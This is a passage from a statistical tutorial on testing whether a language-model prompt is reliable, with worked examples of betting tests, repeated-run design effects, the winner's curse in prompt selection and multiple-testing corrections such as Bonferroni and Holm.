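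Graded losses often vary much less than pass/fail grades, and a better test takes advantage of that. Farzaneh and Simeone describe Bernstein bounds, which use the variance of the losses, and a method based on betting. The shop starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the prompt is reliable. Before each execution it chooses a stake $b$ between 0 and $1/(1-\alpha)$, and after seeing the loss $\ell$ it multiplies its money by

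$$1+b(\alpha-\ell).$$

The shop's money grows when the loss is below $\alpha$ and shrinks when it is above. If the prompt is unreliable, the average multiplier is $1+b(\alpha-R)$, which is at most 1, so the shop can't expect to gain money. Its final sum is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the prompt is unreliable. The shop approves the prompt if this sum reaches $1/\delta$, which, by Markov's inequality, happens with probability at most $\delta$ for an unreliable prompt.

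Suppose a summarising prompt has a loss of exactly 0.1 on every input, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$. Hoeffding's test needs 116 inputs. In the betting test, the maximum bet, $b=1.25$, multiplies the money by 1.125 after each input and reaches the required 10 units after 20 inputs, but a single loss of 1 would wipe out all the money. Betting half as much would leave some money after such a loss, but if every loss is 0.1, it takes 38 inputs to reach 10 units.

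With pass/fail grades and no failures, betting the maximum stake requires 11 successes, the same as the binomial test, and turns one unit into 11.6. Once there are failures, betting does worse than the binomial test for a fixed number of executions. After 8 failures in 63 executions, the half stake leaves the shop with 2.5 units, too few to approve the prompt, though the binomial test approves it. The binomial test is therefore the better choice for pass/fail grading with a fixed sample, and betting is more useful for graded losses or when the shop wants to stop early.

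Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, used real data to test both methods for graded losses on whether an adjusted confidence score predicted a model's correctness better than the original score. In 47,400 replayed tests, betting adopted a better score 42.95% of the time, while a Bernstein bound with an estimated variance did so 15.09% of the time. They averaged the results of five stakes instead of picking one, which is valid because the average of several e-values is also an e-value.

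### Running the same inputs again

All these counts assume a new input for every execution. Labelled inputs are often scarce, though, and it is tempting to run each one many times. Suppose the shop runs $K$ messages $M$ times each, and let $q$ again be the prompt's probability of failing on a given message. The two parts of the variance, from differences between messages and from the model's own variation, then combine into

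$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{R(1-R)}{KM}\bigl[1+(M-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Here $\rho=\mathrm{Var}(q)/[R(1-R)]$ is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the grades of two runs on the same message. It is 0 if every message has the same chance of failing, and 1 if each message either always passes or always fails. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be with $KM$ different messages, each run once.

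With 20 messages, 50 runs each and $\rho=0.6$, the design effect is $1+49\times0.6=30.4$, so the 1,000 executions give about as much information as 33 independent ones. More runs per message would hardly help, since even an unlimited number on the same 20 messages would be equivalent to only $20/0.6$, or about 33.3, independent executions.

Ignoring the design effect makes results look far more precise than they are. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks whose success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. As they added runs, the incorrect figure kept shrinking, but the correct one levelled off because the number of tasks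 stayed at 20.

Measured values of $\rho$ tend to be high. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, using two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. With the more detailed prompt, the 14 models with consistent settings had a median $\rho$ of 0.74, with a range of 0.59 to 0.95. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. These models are no longer current, and most ran at a low temperature of 0.3, which raises $\rho$.

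Now suppose that all 1,000 executions on the shop's 20 messages succeed. The upper bound on the failure rate is still 13.9%, the same as for a single clean run of each message. The prompt might always fail on one kind of message that makes up 13.9% of the traffic, and there is a 5% chance that none of the 20 messages is of that kind. Treating the 1,000 executions as independent would wrongly give an upper bound of 0.3%.

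A valid test counts each input once. The shop can average the 50 grades for each message into one loss between 0 and 1, then use Hoeffding's test or betting with $n=20$. Dey and colleagues do the same with several answers to one question, because the answers share the question's content and often contain the same mistakes.

Repeats can still be good value if labels are expensive. From Zhou, Wen and colleagues' formula, the number of runs per input that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

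$$M^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a labelled input}}{\text{cost of an execution}}}.$$

If a label costs the shop 30 cents, a run costs 0.3 cents and $\rho=0.6$, the best choice is about eight runs per message. For the same money, this lowers the variance by about 30% compared with running each message once. Most of the budget still goes on labelling new messages.

### Consistency is not correctness

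Some researchers use repeated runs to measure something other than the error rate. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability Matters*, argue that a good prompt should get similar responses each time. They run a prompt $N$ times, convert each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and define semantic stability as the average similarity over all pairs of outputs:

$$\text{stability}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

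The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. If the stability falls below a threshold, a reviewing model looks for and rewrites the part of the prompt that causes the variation, such as the description of the role or task. Chen and colleagues report that this improved accuracy and consistency in a system where one model writes instructions for others.

Stability is cheap to measure because it needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the outputs are right. A prompt that makes the model answer "billing" to every message is perfectly stable and misfiles every message that isn't about billing. Chen and colleagues support their approach with a bound showing that the system's result stays close to the intended one when the outputs vary little, but such a bound only works if the outputs are right on average. If the shop's prompt fails on a message with probability $q$, two runs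 on that message get different grades with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is the same for a message that fails 5% of the time as for one that fails 95% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also found that the noise from sampling responses depends only on the total number of responses. With 128 responses per prompt, it made no difference whether they used many questions with few responses each or few questions with many. This is consistent with the case for new inputs, because they measured noise around a prompt's score on a given set of questions. Their response term leaves out the variation due to which questions are in the set, which is usually the larger problem for a prompt that will be used on new questions.

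### Temperature zero

Even with the temperature set to 0, the same input often gives different outputs, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out for commercial services. At this setting the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, which should in principle make its outputs consistent.

This happens because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast inference software, the order depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests processed together. If two candidates for the next word are almost tied, that change can reverse their order, and everything after that word may then differ. The output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

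*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested two models for medical tasks on local hardware. When the server handled one request at a time, all 20 runs gave the same output in each of 12 test conditions. When it was also handling other requests, four of the 12 conditions produced more than one output. In *Instability Floors* (2026), run-to-run instability at temperature 0 fell to zero for three of four local models. It remained at 0.027 for the fourth and at 0.023 for a model hosted by an outside company.

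Changes to the software can have larger effects. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that switching between implementations of attention, a central step in the model's calculation, altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. But different text doesn't necessarily change the grade, since the shop accepts different wording in the model's reasoning as long as the category is right.

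Many leading models no longer let users set the temperature. In a catalogue of 205 models, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counted 33 without a working temperature control, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Some reject the setting and others silently ignore it. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface returns an error when a request sets the temperature to 0, but the same request succeeds through the intermediary OpenRouter, so a user may wrongly believe that the setting took effect.

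When temperature 0 removes most of the variation between runs, repeated runs become less informative. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that the remaining variation is limited to the few items on which the model is nearly undecided. Almost every message then always passes or always fails, so $\rho$ is close to 1, and 50 runs on each of 20 messages give little more information than one run on each. The shop still needs just as many different messages to find out how often the prompt is wrong.

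### When every run has to succeed

Sometimes consistency is part of the requirement. A customer who sends the same question twice should not get two different answers, and an automated system may carry out the same task every night. The relevant quantity is then the probability that $k$ runs on one input all succeed, which researchers write as pass^k. It is the strict counterpart of pass@k, which needs only one success. For a randomly chosen input, it equals

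$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^k\right].$$

Two prompts with the same average error can differ widely in how often all eight runs succeed. If a prompt always fails on 10% of messages and never on the rest, all eight runs succeed for 90% of messages. If every message has a 10% chance of failing on each run, all eight succeed with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the word "reliability" for this all-runs probability, whereas a prompt that is reliable in the sense of $R\le\alpha$ only needs a low average error.

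*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives figures for recent models on auditing tasks, with eight runs per task. The last column is calculated from the first two as $\rho=(P_2-P_1^2)/[P_1(1-P_1)]$, where $P_1$ is the chance that one run succeeds and $P_2$ is the chance that two runs both succeed.

| Model | One run succeeds | Two of two succeed | Eight of eight succeed | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
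| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have nearly the same single-run score, but Gemini solves 18% of the tasks every time, while Kimi solves almost none of them every time. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 44% of the tasks in all eight runs, but would solve only 5% that consistently if every task were equally hard for it. The implied correlations suggest that $\rho=0.6$ is a reasonable planning value for some current models, though the value depends on both the tasks and the model.

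The unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failure. If a message passes 9 of 10 runs, the estimate for five runs is $\binom{9}{5}/\binom{10}{5}$, or 50%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the simpler estimate, $0.9^5$ or 59%, is too high on average because raising an uncertain probability to a power exaggerates lucky results.

The shop can certify such a requirement with the exact test by treating a group of runs as one trial. It runs each message eight times and records a failure if any run is wrong. If eleven messages produce no failures, which takes 88 executions, the shop can conclude at $\delta=0.1$ that at most 20% of messages would get at least one wrong answer in eight runs. The binomial calculation is valid because each message contributes one result.

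Repeated runs are also the right measurement when the inputs will never change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's method of tallying repeated responses suits a bank that wants to know how a model classifies one borrower profile. There are no new inputs to sample, so 59 runs without an error do show at 95% confidence that the error rate on that task is at most 5%. This assumes that the runs are independent, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge nobody can verify for a closed model behind a commercial interface. If the provider stores a response and returns it again, 59 identical outputs may come from a single execution.

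Repeated runs help for a different reason when comparing two systems on the same inputs. An input that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the other, so much of the difference between inputs cancels out and the variation between runs matters more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this variation was usually the larger source of noise in comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated runs cut the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. In a test against a fixed tolerance, the differences between inputs don't cancel out because there is no second system, so the shop gains more from labelling new messages than from repeating runs.

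## Why the best-scoring prompt looks better than it is

The exact binomial test suits a prompt that the shop chose before looking at the certification data. More often, the shop tests a pool of candidates and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Its observed error rate is then lower, on average, than its true error rate, even if the grading is perfect and every candidate is tested on a fair sample of messages. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

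### One hundred equally bad prompts

Suppose the pool contains 100 prompts, each with a true error rate of 25%. The shop accepts at most 20%, so none of them is reliable. It tests each prompt on its own random sample of 50 messages. A prompt fails 12.5 times on average, but has a 26% chance of failing 10 times or fewer, so about 26 of the 100 prompts appear to meet the 20% limit. The best-scoring prompt fails 5.4 times on average. In two-thirds of repetitions of the whole test, it fails five or six times, which gives a measured error rate of 10 to 12% even though its true rate is 25%.

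A prompt's observed error is its true error plus luck. For a prompt chosen before testing, the luck averages out to zero. The best-scoring prompt has the lowest sum of the two, so luck has usually lowered its observed error. If all the prompts have the same true error, luck alone determines which one scores best.

Applying the exact test to the best-scoring prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a valid test has to account for the number of candidates. At $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the test allows up to five failures in 50 executions. A single prompt with a 25% error rate passes only 0.7% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 such prompts passes is 51%.

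If the scores are roughly normal, the winner's observed error is too low by about

$$\kappa_N\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $n$ is the number of inputs per candidate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single loss. The factor $\kappa_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. In the example, the formula gives 15.4 percentage points, close to the exact 14.2. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, use the simpler approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$, which gives 18.6 points here and is accurate only for very large pools.

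The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks faster with the number of messages each prompt is tested on. It would be about 20 points with 1,000 prompts instead of 100, and about 5 points with 500 messages per prompt instead of 50.

### Shared inputs and similar prompts

Labels cost money, so the shop would normally run every prompt on the same 50 messages. On average, 26 of the 100 prompts still appear to meet the limit, because sharing messages doesn't change each prompt's chance of doing so. But the prompts tend to pass or fail together, since an easy batch of messages lowers every prompt's observed error. If all 100 prompts failed on the same messages, all of them would appear to meet the limit in 26% of repetitions and none in the rest. There would then be no winner's curse, because every prompt would have the same observed error.

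Real pools fall between these extremes. Let $r$ be the correlation between the losses of two prompts on the same input. Luck that affects all prompts equally doesn't help any of them win, so the bias becomes

$$\kappa_N\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{n}}.$$

With a correlation of $r=0.6$, the bias in the example falls from 15.4 to 9.7 points. Li and Long prove that for losses between 0 and 1, the average bias can't exceed $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$, whatever the correlation. For $N=100$ prompts and $n=50$ messages, the bound is 21.5 points.

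Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much it helps to test every configuration on the same questions when labels are scarce. They took eight configurations of a small Qwen model, which differed in temperature, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and simulated choosing the best with 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the accuracy of the truly best configuration by 3.1 points on average. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, the excess was 18.9 points. Sharing the questions takes 512 runs instead of 64, so part of the improvement comes from more testing.

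Prompts for the same task can be very similar. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates that a pool of 105 to 111 prompts, tested on three classification tasks with two small models, behaves like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Prompts written by a language model, in the style of Automatic Prompt Engineer, varied the least. Their effective number of independent candidates was 2 to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14 to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases.

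The bias still reached 8.8 points on Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with 100 prompts and 100 test items. Three or four independent candidates would produce a bias of only about 5 points on 100 items, so the effective number of candidates is at best a rough guide.

### Separating real gains from luck

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model a common version of this choice, in which a current prompt $\lambda_0$ competes with $N$ rewrites of it. All of them run on the same $n$ inputs. The measured gain of rewrite $k$ is the drop in observed error, which consists of three parts:

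$$\hat\Delta_k=\hat R(\lambda_0)-\hat R(\lambda_k)=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k.$$

The true gain is $\Delta_k$. The shared noise $c$ arises because every rewrite is compared with the same current prompt on the same inputs. If the current prompt scored low on them by chance, all the rewrites appear to gain. The separate noise $\eta_k$ is specific to one rewrite and can give it the top score. Its variance is $e_\eta^2=v_{cc}/n$, where $v_{cc}$ is half the variance across inputs of the difference between two rewrites' grades. The shop can estimate $v_{cc}$ from the grades it already has.

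Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true gains among the rewrites. The shrinkage factor is

$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e_\eta^2}.$$

If the winner's measured gain is 5 points above the average rewrite's and $h^2=0.36$, its expected true lead is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 points. On fresh inputs the shared noise averages zero, and the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by $(1-h^2)\,\kappa_N\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}$ on average.

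The table applies the model to four rewrites whose true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points. The separate noise is 8 points with 16 inputs and halves each time the number of inputs quadruples.

| Inputs | Shrinkage factor | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 0.69 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

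Testing the prompts on more inputs shrinks the winner's measured lead but increases its true lead, because chance has less effect on which prompt wins. Choosing the truly best prompt would give a true lead of 3.1 points.

Hu and Tang checked the shrinkage factor in nine settings by choosing the best rewrite on a small sample and measuring its lead again on other inputs. With 16 inputs, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Across sample sizes from 8 to 256, the predicted share was off by 0.064 on average.

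The curse can arise even with a single rewrite if the shop keeps it only when it looks better. Suppose a rewrite is truly worse than the current prompt by one standard deviation of the noise. It still has a 16% chance of looking better, and when it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.5 standard deviations on average.

### Reported and real gains in optimization runs

In a pre-registered study by Hu and Tang, two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, revised their own instructions over 20 rounds. In each round the model wrote four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same for all 20 rounds. Hu and Tang ran every setting with eight random seeds and measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items.

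The tasks were TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types; Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types; and GSM8K. The table shows averages in percentage points.

| Model and task | Excess of final score over held-out accuracy: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
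| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

Final selection scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. Gains in held-out accuracy varied much more between tasks. On TREC, the instructions improved a lot, and a larger selection set led to better instructions. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

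These models are small and started from one-sentence instructions, which are easy to improve. Hu and Tang therefore also tested the newer Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 items, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

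Hu and Tang also tested GEPA and MIPROv2, with five seeds per setting. Qwen3.5-4B performed the tasks, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. The GEPA figures are for a budget of 2,250 executions.

| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Gain in validation score | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
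| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The overstatement reached 26.5 points for GEPA and 6.6 for MIPROv2. It matters to users who take the validation score in the optimizer's log as the accuracy to expect. It doesn't cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets.

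Commercial models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, using validation sets of 14 to 32 questions. Over 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 points in the test. Twelve of the edited prompts improved on the original in validation, but three of those did worse than the original in the test.

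### Whether the winner is still a good choice

A prompt with an inflated score can still be the best one in the pool. The regret of a choice is the chosen prompt's true error minus the lowest true error in the pool. Among the 100 equally bad prompts, the winner's score is wrong by 14 points, but the regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. The winner is still unfit for use because its true error exceeds the limit.

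The size of the inflation is therefore a poor guide to the regret. In Viakhirev and colleagues' simulations on GSM8K, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's accuracy by 1.1 points with shared questions and by 6.9 with separate ones, but the regret was almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.45 points. On MMLU-Pro, however, separate questions raised the regret from 0.4 to 2.5 points.

GEPA and MIPROv2 differ in a similar way. GEPA's validation scores on TREC were far too high with 16 items, yet the prompts it returned were about as good as those it chose with 256. Testing each candidate on fewer items takes less compute, so GEPA could try 91 candidates instead of 9 on the same budget, and the wider search apparently made up for the noisier choice. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions with 16 items as with 256. With 16, it overstated its score on TREC by only 5.5 points, but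 it lost half of the available gain because the choice was noisy.

Other optimizers have also found useful prompts with small samples. In *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran an optimizer called OPRO on three reasoning benchmarks. Average test accuracy rose from 62.0% to 65.7% with small random evaluation sets, and only to 66.3% with sets two to three and a half times as large. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on 24 tasks raised the average score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, though the gain was smaller than in validation.

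Small samples can also miss large differences. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but scored 8.3 points apart on 120 new ones. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the chosen prompt beat the average candidate by a median of only 1.7 points on inputs the search had not used.

Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied both inflation and regret in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They tested prompts for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and measured each prompt's accuracy on the group where it did worst. In CivilComments, a set of online comments to check for toxicity, the groups are eight identities that a comment may mention, such as a religion or race. The best of 36 prompts beat the original by 1.9 points in worst-group accuracy.

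To find out how much the best prompt would gain by luck alone, Marchenko and Somov resampled the test comments 4,000 times and subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage. The best of the 36 still gained 2.7 points on average, so the observed gain of 1.9 points is no evidence of improvement. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 from luck. Luck produced a gain of at least 3.8 points in only 1.4% of the resamples.

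Picking the worst group, like picking the best prompt, means selecting from noisy scores, and it can hide a gain. In a toxicity test in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy by 6.1 points on Amharic, which had been the language with the lowest accuracy. German then became the lowest, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points.

Marchenko and Somov also used the six-language test to check whether noise had made the optimizers discard better prompts. For each of 12 runs, they compared the returned prompt with the run's other candidates. The best candidate on the test data scored 2.1 points higher than the returned prompt on average, but this gap is also inflated by the winner's curse, because it comes from picking the best of several noisy scores. When they picked the best candidate on one half of the test data and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the difference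 was −0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to +1.1.

Selection noise therefore did little harm to these optimizers' results, probably because the candidates were nearly equal. The result covers one benchmark and one model, and it rules out only an average regret above 1.1 points. In individual runs, the test could detect only large losses. A noisy choice could do more harm in a pool whose prompts differ more.

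### Correcting the winner's score

One remedy is to calculate the expected bias and subtract it, but this requires knowing the effective number of prompts, meaning how many independent prompts would produce the same bias. For 100 prompts, each with a 25% error rate on 50 messages, the correction is 15.4 points if the prompts are independent but only 5.2 if they behave like three independent ones. *The Winner’s Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compares six ways of reporting the winner's score and concludes that correcting for the full number of prompts overshoots so much that it is better to make no correction. Correcting for the effective number gave an average squared error at least as low as any other method's.

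Hu and Tang tried a different correction, multiplying each winner's measured lead by the loop's estimate of the shrinkage factor. Over 151 runs with 16 selection items, this cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7. The correction was much less reliable in particular settings, where the average error still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Repeated selection on the same items builds up an error that all later candidates share, and the shrinkage factor can't reflect this error because it depends on differences between candidates.

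A simpler solution is to run the chosen prompt on labelled inputs that weren't used to choose it. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, so the new observed error is right on average, and the exact binomial test is valid again. If the shop runs the best of the 100 bad prompts on 50 new messages, the chance of wrongly approving it falls from 51% to 0.7%.

Hu and Tang tested this remedy by running the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items each. That took 128 executions, a tenth of the number a run with 16 selection items uses on its candidates. The average bias disappeared, and the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, or to 4.4 with 128 fresh items. The average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so 64 items are often too few to tell whether a particular run helped. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would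 take a few hundred items.

The uncertainty is similar for a single prompt's error rate. If the shop's winning prompt fails on 12 of 50 fresh messages, the observed error is 24%, but the 95% upper bound is about 36%. Holding back messages for this check also leaves fewer for choosing the prompt, so the shop may get a less biased score but choose a slightly worse prompt.

Testing a prompt on fresh inputs corrects its score only for the model used in the test. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts with significant gains on the worst group and ran them on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model.

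If the shop runs five finalists on the held-out messages and deploys the best, that prompt's score is again too high because the same messages were used to choose it, although the error is smaller than with 100 candidates. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose repeatedly splitting the data to report the results of such searches. To approve prompts from a pool using a single set of labelled messages, the shop needs a test that accounts for the whole pool.

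## Testing a fixed set of prompts together

The usual test for a whole pool is a procedure called learn-then-test. *Learn then Test* developed it for any adjustable setting of a trained model, and a prompt is one such setting. For the shop it has five steps:

1. Fix the $N$ candidate prompts, the loss, the tolerance $\alpha$ and the failure probability $\delta$.
2. Reserve $n$ labelled messages as certification data.
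3. Run every prompt on these messages and calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that its true error exceeds $\alpha$.
4. Compare the p-values with thresholds that allow for the number of prompts.
5. Return the prompts that pass as the certified set, which may be empty, and deploy one of them.

### Why each step is needed

The binomial p-value assumes that the messages were drawn at random, independently of the prompt. That assumption fails if an optimizer has rewritten the prompt to avoid its failures on those same messages. The p-value would then be small, but it would only measure how well the prompt fits these messages. The shop therefore has to fix the pool of prompts first and keep the certification data away from any person or program that writes them.

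Fixing the pool also ensures that the correction counts every prompt tested. Suppose the shop runs 100 prompts on 50 messages each, discards the 95 worst, and then corrects for five tests instead of 100. If all 100 prompts have a true error just over 20% and each is tested on its own set of messages, at least one wrongly passes in about 85% of repetitions.

The number of messages must also be fixed. Zecchin and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only tests planned in advance, and they designed an adaptive version of the procedure for users who want to stop early.

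For pass/fail grading, the exact binomial p-value is the best choice in step 3. For graded losses, *Learn then Test* uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of a sharper form of Hoeffding's bound and the binomial tail multiplied by $e\approx 2.72$. If a prompt has to meet several limits, its p-value is the largest of the p-values for the separate limits. This works because a prompt that breaks a limit rarely gets a small p-value for that limit, and the largest p-value is at least as large.

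Step 4 deals with the winner's curse, since a threshold that is right for one prompt is too lenient for the best of many.

### The Bonferroni guarantee

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides $\delta$ equally among the prompts and certifies prompt $k$ if $p_k\le\delta/N$. The proof that this keeps the family-wise error rate (FWER) at or below $\delta$ is short. Let $U$ be the set of unreliable prompts in the pool. A family-wise error means that at least one prompt in $U$ passes, so

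$$\mathrm{FWER}=\mathbb{P}\left(p_k\le\tfrac{\delta}{N}\text{ for some }k\in U\right)\le\sum_{k\in U}\mathbb{P}\left(p_k\le\tfrac{\delta}{N}\right)\le|U|\,\frac{\delta}{N}\le\delta.$$

The first inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The second follows from the definition of a p-value. Both steps hold however the p-values depend on each other, so the shop can run all its prompts on the same messages.

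The proof also shows when Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. If only a fifth of the pool is unreliable, the FWER is at most $\delta/5$. It is lower still if the prompts tend to fail on the same messages, because a single unlucky sample can then make several unreliable prompts pass, and the sum counts that sample once for each of them.

### Five prompts and four corrections

Suppose the shop tests five prompts on 200 messages, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, and they fail on 22, 27, 30, 33 and 38 messages. All five observed error rates are below 20%, so someone who only compared them with the limit would approve every prompt. The table gives the exact p-values and the threshold that each correction applies.

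| Failures | Observed error | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed sequence | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 11.0% | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 27 | 13.5% | 0.011 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 15.0% | 0.043 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 33 | 16.5% | 0.124 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 38 | 19.0% | 0.402 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Certified** | | | **2** | **2** | **3** | **3** |

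**Bonferroni** uses a threshold of 0.1/5 = 0.02 for every prompt, which allows up to 28 failures. Two prompts pass.

**Holm's procedure** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with $\delta/N$, $\delta/(N-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The third prompt's p-value is 0.043, above its threshold of 0.033, so Holm certifies two prompts, as Bonferroni does. With 29 failures, the third prompt's p-value would have been 0.028, and Holm would have certified it but Bonferroni would not.

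Holm can relax its thresholds and still keep the probability of a family-wise error at or below $\delta$. In the sorted list, only reliable prompts come before the first unreliable prompt that Holm certifies, so at least $|U|$ prompts remain at that point and the threshold is at most $\delta/|U|$. A family-wise error therefore requires at least one of the $|U|$ unreliable prompts to have a p-value of $\delta/|U|$ or less, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Holm certifies every prompt that Bonferroni does and needs no extra assumptions, so Bonferroni's only advantage is that it is simpler.

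In **fixed-sequence testing**, the shop must put the prompts in order before looking at the certification data. It then tests each one at the full $\delta$ and stops at the first that doesn't pass. If the order matches the table, the first three prompts pass and testing stops at the fourth, which has 33 failures, one more than allowed. The shop doesn't need to divide $\delta$ among the prompts because a family-wise error can only occur if the first unreliable prompt in the sequence passes, and that prompt has at most a $\delta$ chance of passing.

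Any order is valid, but a poor one may certify no prompts. Of the 120 possible orders of these five prompts, 12 certify all three and 48 certify none, because they begin with one of the two weakest. The shop can take the order from the optimizer's validation scores or from a trial on other messages. It can't sort the prompts by the p-values it is about to test, because that would certify every prompt with $p\le\delta$, the same result as making no correction.

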